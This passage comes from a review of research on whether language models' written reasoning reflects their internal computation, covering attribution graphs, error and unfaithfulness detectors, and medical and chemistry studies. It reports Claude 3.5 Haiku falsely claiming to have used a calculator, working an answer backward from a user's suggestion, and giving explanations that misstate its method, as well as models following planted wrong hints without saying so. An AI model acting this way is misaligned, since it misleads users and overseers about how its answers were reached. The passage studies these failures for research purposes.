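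If a feature is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. So a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers, and has to combine the results of narrower features.

Interventions mostly confirmed the separate routes. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

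Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But when they traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The description is partly right, since Haiku does use a memorized fact about 6 and 9. However, it doesn't carry the 1, and instead gets the tens digit from its estimate of the sum's size.

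The explanation gives a valid method for addition but is unfaithful to the model's own computation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to how each ability develops. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding emerges from adjustments to its weights and need not resemble those explanations.

However, Haiku wrote this explanation after the answer, so it could not have used the explanation as working memory. If it had written "carry the 1" first, that text might have been part of the computation, as the partial sums were in Kang and colleagues' additions.

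The same addition features are also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer, 1995, again depends on 36 + 59. The "6 and 9" lookup feature was active, and when the researchers swapped it for a "9 and 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. In an astronomical table, the feature was active where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Haiku predicted that the observation would end at minute 45. A model used for scientific work may therefore do arithmetic to produce a date or a measurement without any sign of it in the text.

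Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 made "9" a more likely output, but other features represented that a multiplication was still to come. The features for 4 + 5 then helped compute 27.

### Written calculations with and without a computation behind them

Three further cases concern steps Haiku wrote before its final answer. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64 to get 0.8, so the written step matched the internal one.

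In another example, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without regard for whether it is true. They concede that the graph may have missed something, such as a preference for certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

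The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give the user's answer. Haiku gave 0.8 as the cosine. The graph shows that it got this value by dividing the 4 in the user's message by the 5 it was about to multiply by.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, Haiku's steps in the cosine problem consistently led to the new number. In the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

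A fact-check or a text edit might not have exposed the false step. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the written value would have passed a check to one decimal place. If an experimenter had changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well have multiplied by 5 and answered 3. The edit would then show that the answer depended on the written step, even though the step misstates where the number came from. In Macar and colleagues' "nudged" traces, an unmentioned hint similarly influences the answer through the written steps.

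### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The cosine problems were also artificial, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. The cases show that a written calculation can match the internal one, have no internal calculation behind it, or be worked backward from a suggested answer, but they don't show how often each happens.

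Holding attention fixed leaves a larger gap. The graph of the cosine problem shows how Haiku turned 4 and 5 into 0.8, but not why it attended to the user's answer. Ameisen and colleagues give a clearer example, in which Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph for its answer, "B", shows little more than that the letter B appeared next to the right option, because Haiku selected 1945 through its attention patterns. This form of the method is therefore poorly suited to the multiple-choice exams that supply much of the evidence on hints and early answers.

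The replacement model may also reach its output through different steps than the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that an intervention had reasonably similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one cause. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because the one-step version may need fewer of them. Preliminary evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in real language models.

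In the Dallas example, the graph had direct connections from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues interpret these connections as a shortcut running alongside the two-step inference, but they could also be a longer route that the transcoder has compressed.

Finally, each graph explains a single token, but a reasoning trace can contain thousands. A trace in which an abandoned approach later reappears would require many graphs, linked by the attention patterns that the method doesn't explain.

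### Using the graphs to detect wrong steps

Inspecting graphs by hand is slow, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the True-Thinking Score) tried to automate part of the work in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), uses the attribution graph of a written step to predict whether the step is correct.

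They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary language model, and replaced each MLP with its own transcoder. They avoided reasoning models on purpose, since searching and backtracking could obscure the computation behind a single step. For every step the modified model wrote, they built a graph, pruned it and summarized it as a list of measurements in three families:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
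- statistics on how active and influential the features were, and in which layers
- the shape of the network, such as how densely its nodes connect

A classifier then learned to separate correct from incorrect steps in solving true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program labelled the steps for the first two tasks, and a larger language model labelled those for GSM8K, with people reviewing a substantial share.

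The table gives the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The last row gives the result for the best comparison method, which in each case used only the model's output probabilities.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
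| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Best comparison method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

CRV clearly outperforms the other methods when it is trained and tested on the same kind of task. The comparison favors it somewhat, because most of the other methods were not trained on labelled steps. But one that was, a simple probe on the step's average activations, scored only 0.54 on arithmetic and 0.56 on GSM8K.

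CRV is less impressive as a practical error detector than its scores suggest. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues do not propose it for routine use because it requires too much computation.

When CRV is trained on one task and tested on another, it mostly does worse than the comparison methods that need no training. The CRV paper concludes that errors in logic, arithmetic and word problems leave different patterns in the graph. The classifier may instead have learned what a hard step looks like in each task. That would let it tell right steps from wrong ones in that task but not in others. Either way, anyone using CRV to check a model's steps in a subject such as stoichiometry would first have to label many steps from that subject.

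How the features connected also mattered less than the name "structure" suggests, and less than what the features were doing. Removing the measurements of the network's shape lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the statistics on individual features instead lowered it to 0.883.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the step, and the graph for that step contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to get 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

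These two examples were hand-picked. A feature in the last layer acts just before the output, so suppressing it shows what made the model write a multiplication sign, but not why the model got the order of operations wrong. CRV also checks whether a step is correct, not whether it faithfully describes the model's computation, so it presumably wouldn't flag a correct step that the model reached in a way it didn't disclose, as when Haiku explained that it had carried the 1.

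### Comparing the graphs with the written steps

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a method that compares a representation of the model's circuits with a representation of its written reasoning. The method treats a large mismatch as a sign that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

The method traces only a few tokens in each sentence to save computation. It first discards tokens that the model was nearly certain to write, since these probably carry little of the reasoning. For each remaining token, it substitutes another, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. The tokens with the largest effects go into the circuit.

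A small network condenses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers. The average of the model's activations over the same sentence, taken from layer 15, represents the written text. The method then builds two graphs with one node per sentence, one from the circuits and one from the text, and links sentences that follow one another or have similar representations. The score is the smallest mismatch it can achieve by matching the nodes of the two graphs:

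score = min over matchings of [α × difference in links + (1 − α) × difference in sentences]

Training on labelled examples pulls the two graphs together for faithful traces and pushes them apart for unfaithful ones.

Shen and colleagues tested this on traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic (Logic-QA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and difficult biology (HLE-Bio). The F1 score combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags.

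| Questions | Accuracy: CIE-Scorer / best other method | F1: CIE-Scorer / best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-QA | 69.0% / 57.5% | 60.8% / 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% / 68.0% | 71.5% / 67.3% |
| AQuA | 77.0% / 73.7% | 72.8% / 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% / 70.2% | 79.7% / 76.2% |

CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and roughly halved peak memory use. CRV ran out of memory on Logic-QA and HLE-Bio. CIE-Scorer was 68% faster on TruthfulQA and 47% faster on AQuA, the two sets where both methods worked.

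The gains in F1 are modest, and on three of the four sets a language model that only read the trace came within about 4 points of CIE-Scorer. The test is also limited by its human labels, which rest on visible signs in the trace, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen or that don't connect to the conclusion. Reproducing these labels therefore shows that a method agrees with careful readers. Nobody knows whether such a method would detect a trace like Haiku's cosine calculation, which contains no such sign.

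Both graphs come from inside the model, since the "external" one consists of the model's own activations while it processes the text. A mismatch between them could indicate that the model is writing one thing and computing another, but it could also be whatever difference best separated the labelled examples during training.

Transfer between subjects was uneven. A detector trained on the biology questions had a slightly higher F1 score on Logic-QA than one trained on Logic-QA itself. But most transfers to or from the algebra problems kept less than half of the score, so the faithfulness detector, like CRV, carries over poorly between mathematics and other kinds of question.

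### Whether "reasoning features" respond to reasoning

These methods depend on knowing what a feature represents. This is unusually easy to check for addition because Ameisen and colleagues could record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. From text examples alone, they had first mistaken the "6 and 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. A similar mistake would be harder to catch for a concept such as deduction or backtracking, which has no complete list of cases to test.

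Researchers usually look for reasoning features by running a model on texts with step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary texts, then keeping the features that are much more active on the reasoning texts. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025), Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders to study two small open language models, both from the Pythia family, on GSM8K math problems. Copying a few features from runs with written steps into runs without them made the answer more probable in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one.

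Such a result shows that the features influence the answer, but not whether they represent reasoning or something that accompanies it, such as the style of a worked solution. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual method of selecting features cannot distinguish the two, because words like "wait", "but" and "let" are also more common in reasoning texts.

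They first show why a sparse autoencoder might prefer the words. In a simplified model, the activations on a reasoning text are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a single direction that stands for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is the varied content of the reasoning, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder looks for a code z that rebuilds h from these directions, with a penalty λ on the total size of the code's entries. The penalty shrinks every entry by λ/2 and removes those that are smaller than that.

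Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and the reasoning is spread over 100 directions. The cue's entry shrinks from 1 to 0.8. A typical entry for the reasoning is only about 0.1, so nearly all of the reasoning entries become zero. Measured by squared length, the code keeps 64% of the cue and, by a bound that Ma and colleagues prove, at most 5.4% of the reasoning. With 400 directions, that bound falls below 0.01%.

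This explains how the problem could arise, but real autoencoders learn their own directions, and reasoning may not be spread so evenly. The main evidence comes from experiments on six models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. If the feature represented reasoning, these words alone should have had little effect on its activation.

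Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. This range includes weak responses, and Ma and colleagues inserted the words in several ways and counted only the strongest result, which raises the total. In their three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large response. For the distilled R1 model, that share was 46% on mathematics problems and 25% on general questions.

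The features that did not respond went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detects, then had up to ten attempts to write ordinary text that would activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that would not. Ordinary text succeeded if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase succeeded if it produced less than 5%. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a true reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

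The standard is strict, since a feature that tracks real reasoning in most texts could still fail if a persistent adversary found a few exceptions. Gemini also made the final classification. The moves that such phrases introduce may also be part of reasoning. A feature active on "Let's break down" might help the model start breaking a problem into parts, much as the planning sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' study determined what came next.

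Ma and colleagues tested whether strengthening three features in Gemma 3 12B would improve its performance. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They call these changes minimal in the abstract, but the last two are large. The lowest score is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's output more generally. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the features had a role in reasoning.

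The result therefore casts doubt on labeling a single feature "reflection" or "deduction" when the only evidence is that it is more active on reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that a feature could respond to both wording and reasoning. The result casts less doubt on the addition circuit, where researchers could check each feature on every problem and predict how the answer should change.

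*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness, which is that features tied to single tokens miss information about a whole step. The autoencoder is given the problem and the earlier steps, and condenses the new step into a few active features. Because it already has the earlier text, these features should hold only what the new step adds.

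A classifier using step-level features was right 79% to 81% of the time about whether a GSM8K step was correct, compared with 74% for the best token-level version and 70% for a naive baseline. On MATH-500, a harder set, the token-level version did slightly better, at 87% versus 83% to 86%. The step-level features were much better for predicting a step's length and first word.

Yang and colleagues' design does not support their conclusion that models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it, because the autoencoder reads the finished step. The autoencoder is also itself a language model, which they trained from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B to reconstruct written steps. Its features must therefore contain enough information to rewrite the step, including its length and first word, regardless of what happened inside the model that originally wrote it. The features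 are still useful for choosing among answers. Accuracy improved on several benchmarks when Yang and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by the predicted correctness of its steps.

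## Medical questions and diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues also drew attribution graphs, which map the features that led to a chosen token, for four short clinical cases. In each, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to propose one question to ask a patient. In the case they studied most closely, the model's written explanation largely matched the graph.

### A diagnosis active before Haiku names it

The patient was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Haiku's two most likely suggestions were to ask about visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that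 this symptom can mean the illness is becoming severe.

The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for the condition were active before Haiku had named it. The features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, the main alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two most likely answers.

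When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for those further signs switched off too. Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. So the leading diagnosis had helped cause the original question, and without it the runner-up diagnosis apparently shaped the question instead.

This supports the main claim in Haiku's explanation, that preeclampsia was the reason for the question. It does not confirm the more specific claim that Haiku chose visual disturbances because they signal a worsening illness, since the graph shows only that preeclampsia made Haiku likely to write this symptom. As in the addition example, the explanation came after the answer. If the explanation changed to fit "decreased appetite", that would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the new answer would already be part of Haiku's input when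 it generated the explanation.

The explanation is harder to check in another case, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku proposed asking about chest pain and wrote that it would raise suspicion of an acute, life-threatening heart condition. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness activated features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also made "chest" a more likely output, but the listed symptoms contributed little to activating them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of the condition had influenced its choice of question at all.

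The researchers chose textbook cases, and warn that real diagnosis is usually more ambiguous. Even on these cases, Haiku seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

### Removing the evidence that a step cites

Outside researchers cannot draw such graphs for most commercial models because they lack access to the activations. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, instead changed the questions they gave to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and examined the answers. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam.

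Each model answered in at most five steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The experimenters then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" in the question and asked again. They counted a step as causal if redacting its quotation changed the answer.

The paper calls this removing reasoning steps, but the experimenters never edited the written steps, and the model wrote new ones each time. The test measures whether the answer depends on the evidence that a step cites. This is relevant to faithfulness, but it does not show whether the answer depends on the step itself.

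| Model | Accuracy on full question | Accuracy after a redaction | Redactions that changed the answer | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

A later review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), cites this study as finding that only about ten percent of steps are individually causal. The figure is accurate, but it refers to the quoted evidence, so it does not mean that a model could do without ninety percent of what it wrote.

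The last two columns are also easy to misread. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed, and Jiang and colleagues say they did so about equally often. But the two columns have different denominators. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so 5% of the first group is about 4.6 questions and 31% of the second is about 2.5. The same calculation gives 9.5 against 2.0 for Claude and 8.0 against 2.4 for Gemini. Redactions did more harm than good in all three models, as the fall in accuracy confirms. (The paper's text puts Claude's fall at 1 point, but its table gives 8, which fits this calculation.)

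The rates at which wrong answers became right are based on only 8 to 14 questions per model. Some of those answers might have changed even if the experimenters had simply repeated the question, and the test has no correction for this.

### Redundant evidence and rationalization look the same

In the paper's example question, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" removes almost no information, because the next sentence describes several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The hair and the blood cells also point to this answer.

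Suppose a model chooses Chediak-Higashi whenever at least two of the three findings are present. Redacting any one finding leaves the other two, so the answer never changes and all three steps score zero, even though the model relied on exactly the findings it listed. The steps would also score zero for a model that had memorized the question, recognized it from the remaining text and added the three findings as a post-hoc rationalization.

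Redacting two findings at once could distinguish these models, since the first would change its answer while the second might not. Zhao and colleagues addressed a similar problem in mathematics by testing each step with the earlier steps both intact and altered. Afolabi and colleagues redacted only one quotation at a time and describe their figures as a lower bound on causal influence. Their result of about 10% is compatible with rationalization, but one would also expect it from exam questions that give several clues to the same diagnosis.

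### Answer positions and planted hints

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a small version of Turpin and colleagues' test with reordered options. They put three solved examples before each question, all with the correct answer at position B. When the new question's correct answer was elsewhere, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but the pattern had hardly any influence on the answers.

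Gemini's accuracy was 87% with the original answer positions, 80% when the correct answer was at B and 97% when it was elsewhere. Oddly, this suggests a bias against B, if anything. The other two models' accuracy changed by no more than 4 points. Newer models may resist this kind of bias better than those of 2023, or MedQA may be easy enough that they can answer without relying on a pattern.

Planted hints had much larger effects. The experimenters added a line stating that a particular option was correct.

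| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Explanation acknowledged the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it acknowledged the hint. But the hint stated the answer outright, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat that as an order.

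The zeros apply only to the text that Afolabi and colleagues searched, a two-to-four-sentence explanation written for the user. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason in a hidden trace before writing this explanation, and Young found that traces refer to hints far more often than final answers do. The medical result therefore shows what a patient or doctor would see, but the hidden traces may have disclosed more.

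### Editing the written steps

A larger study did alter the written reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, with 30 kinds of edit and about 364,000 generated responses. Edits to the reasoning included cutting it in half, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word and reordering two steps. The researchers removed the original answer and had the model continue from the edited text.

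The median difference in accuracy between answering with and without written steps was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the difference was within 1.6 percentage points. These 11 included two reasoning models: HuatuoGPT-o1, which its developers trained on medical problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of the nine other open models, three were more than 10 points more accurate without written steps, and the rest did about as well either way.

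Accuracy is an imprecise measure of how much a model depends on its written steps, because an edit that makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right leaves accuracy unchanged. The models could also still see the question and solve it again, as in the mathematical experiments on self-repair. But most of these models could reach their usual accuracy without written steps, so it makes sense that damaging the steps had little effect. Boppana and colleagues likewise found that R1's answer was available very early on exam questions that mainly test recall.

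Xu and colleagues also edited the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a finding, or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. They treat this as evidence that the reasoning is disconnected from the question.

That interpretation seems too strong. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and they never both thought the correct answer had clearly changed. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually right, and a good explanation need not mention a patient's new age if age makes no difference. A second language model checked for the meaning of the change, not just the new word, and gave a similar figure of 74.3%. But that figure can't show that the model being tested should have mentioned the change.

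In one example, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and again chose acetazolamide. This is more troubling than leaving out a detail, because the trace misstates the question.

The distilled R1 model less often kept its answer without mentioning the edit, doing so in 51% of cases. In another 36%, its answer changed but its reasoning still did not mention the edit. These cases are better candidates for unfaithfulness because something about the edit apparently affected the answer. But small changes in wording can also tip an uncertain model from one option to another, so the clinical content may not have caused every change.

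The clinicians judged 75 of the changed answers, and both considered 13.3% harmful. In one case, the answer for a patient with signs resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, went from urgent to non-urgent after a change in the patient's age or sex.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful. A decorative explanation might still correctly describe the basis for the model's answer, as Haiku's explanation of the preeclampsia question mostly did.

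### Maps of medical knowledge

Another way to study medical models is to find out which layers handle which kinds of information. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, did this for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. They looked for information about age, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses using four methods:

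- grouping the activations at each layer and measuring how well related concepts cluster together
- using gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each layer's weights (a form of saliency applied to weights instead of tokens)
- removing one layer at a time and having GPT-4o grade how much the response deteriorated
- activation patching between two prompts with different answers

For patching, one prompt described chest pain with shortness of breath, where the expected answer was angina, and the other chest pain with coughing, where it was pneumonia. If D is the model's score for "angina" minus its score for "pneumonia", then

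patching effect = (D patched − D second prompt) / (D first prompt − D second prompt)

Suppose D is 3 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second raises D to 1, the effect is 2/4, or 0.5, meaning that the copy restored half of the difference.

In Llama, which has 80 layers, the map places age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, diseases in 0 to 5 or 27 to 37, and drugs in 15 to 45. Most medical information in Llama therefore seems to lie in the first half of the network. In Qwen and GPT-OSS, most analyses pointed to the second half. The maps also led to more specific findings. At one layer, for example, Llama's representation of age jumps between 17 and 18, and its representations of drugs cluster better by medical specialty than by how the drugs work.

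The locations are approximate. For the clustering method, the map marks where the grouping improves fastest, not where it is best. Llama grouped symptoms most clearly at layer 63 and diseases at layer 58, both well into the second half of its layers. Even there the groups overlapped heavily, with scores of 0.19 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth and that their confidence comes from agreement between methods that sometimes disagree.

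A better map would still not explain a reasoning trace. The prompts were mostly single sentences, such as "A patient has headache", and the models wrote no reasoning before the answers used for patching. The patching test can show that a layer helps produce "angina" as the next word, but not whether a model given a long case reaches that diagnosis through its written steps or writes them to support a diagnosis it has already reached. Both processes could use the same disease information in the same layers. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change that information at one point in the trace and see whether the later steps and the diagnosis changed.

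An earlier study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), used patching to change longer clinical text. It traced the patient's gender to MLPs in the middle layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct. Patching the MLP activations of a single layer consistently changed the gender in the patient descriptions the model wrote.

### The gap in the clinical evidence

Most clinical evaluations score the quality of the written reasoning but do not test how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models wrote diagnoses and justifications for hospital cases, giving 3,033 combinations of case and model. Diagnosis and reasoning scores correlated at 0.85, which the paper says rules out superficial pattern matching. But the correlation would also be high if the models recognized the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards,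 because a correct diagnosis is easier to justify well.

In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) found very few studies of how medical language models reach their conclusions. A year later, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness, by Afolabi and colleagues. Jiang's team found no clinical studies that traced causes through a model's internal representations or measured how far its internal reasoning diverges from its stated reasoning.

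Their narrative review had a single screener and no complete search log, so they could easily have missed relevant work. They do not discuss the study by Xu and colleagues. The preeclampsia experiment and the work on patient gender both intervened on internal representations in clinical prompts, so the first part of the gap is narrower than they state.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on clinical notes and found a feature that responds to mentions of Black identity. It also found evidence that the model associates race with stigmatizing concepts. The model's written reasoning did not reveal this association, so the paper calls the reasoning unfaithful. It is less certain whether the association drove the model's answers. Removing race-related features reduced bias in simplified tasks but worked less well in realistic ones.

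No study appears to have followed a diagnosis through a reasoning model's activations while the model wrote a long trace about an open-ended case. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant later work, examined only the text of such traces. It adapted Gemma 4 31B to clinical reasoning and tested it on 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases, where the two cases in each pair differ in details that change the diagnosis.

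Written reasoning helped more here than on Xu and colleagues' exam questions. The model diagnosed both cases in a pair correctly 53.5% of the time when it answered directly and 63.6% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. When reasoning, it could use up to 3,000 tokens for its first response, mostly for the reasoning itself, and it received another prompt if it had not produced a usable answer.

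The model needed a further prompt to finish in 94 of the 434 cases. In 75 of these, the unfinished text already stated a diagnosis, and the model gave the same one in 67 when prompted. In 35 of the 75, it had explicitly selected the same diagnosis at least twice near the end of its reasoning. Many of the traces had therefore reached a diagnosis but not stopped. In one case, the model changed its diagnosis when it continued, from juvenile arthritis to the correct one, osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Adewuyi and colleagues did not examine activations, so the results don't show whether the model had settled on its diagnoses before it wrote them down.

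## Chemistry models and the molecules they describe

Medical traces are hard to check automatically, because it often takes a clinician to judge whether a statement is right. For many statements about molecules, software is enough. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, compared what four models wrote about molecules with the molecules themselves, then altered the traces to see which parts affected the answers. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied security holes in code.)

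Three of the four models specialize in chemistry. They are Chem-R (8 billion parameters), ChemDFM-R (14 billion) and ether-0 (24 billion). The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model worked on 16,107 problems. In some, the model had to give a molecule that fits a written description, and in others it had to describe a given molecule. In retrosynthesis problems, it had to name reactants that could make a given product. In the rest, it had to generate, edit or improve molecules as instructed.

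### Molecules as text

The chemistry models read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose side branches, and matching digits close a ring. Hydrogen atoms are usually omitted. Ethanol is CCO and acetic acid is CC(=O)O. Aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, where the lowercase letters are the carbon atoms of a benzene ring. A molecule can have several SMILES strings. For example, ethanol can also be written as OCC.

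A functional group is a small arrangement of atoms that tends to react in similar ways in different molecules. In a carboxylic acid group, for example, a carbon atom has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to an OH group. Aspirin contains a carboxylic acid and an ester. It can't contain an amide, because an amide needs a nitrogen atom and aspirin has none. Chemists and these models both use functional groups to explain much of what molecules do.

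### How the checker finds fabricated claims

Li and colleagues built a library of names and synonyms for functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule, which a program uses to find claims in a trace. On problems that ask for a molecule from a description, the program skips groups that the trace mentions only as part of a starting material. Each remaining claim corresponds to a structural pattern. The chemistry software RDKit, rather than a language model, checks the claim by searching for that pattern in the molecular graph, the map of atoms and bonds that a SMILES string encodes.

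The program searches different places depending on the task. When the model writes a molecule from a description, a claim counts as supported if the description names the group, or if the group occurs in the model's answer or the reference answer. In retrosynthesis, a claim counts as supported if the group occurs in the product or the proposed reactants. A claim counts as a fabrication only if the group appears in none of the places searched. This standard is lenient, since a claim passes even if the group exists only in the model's own wrong answer.

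If u is the share of a trace's claims that have no support, the fabrication score is

ER = min(100, κu)

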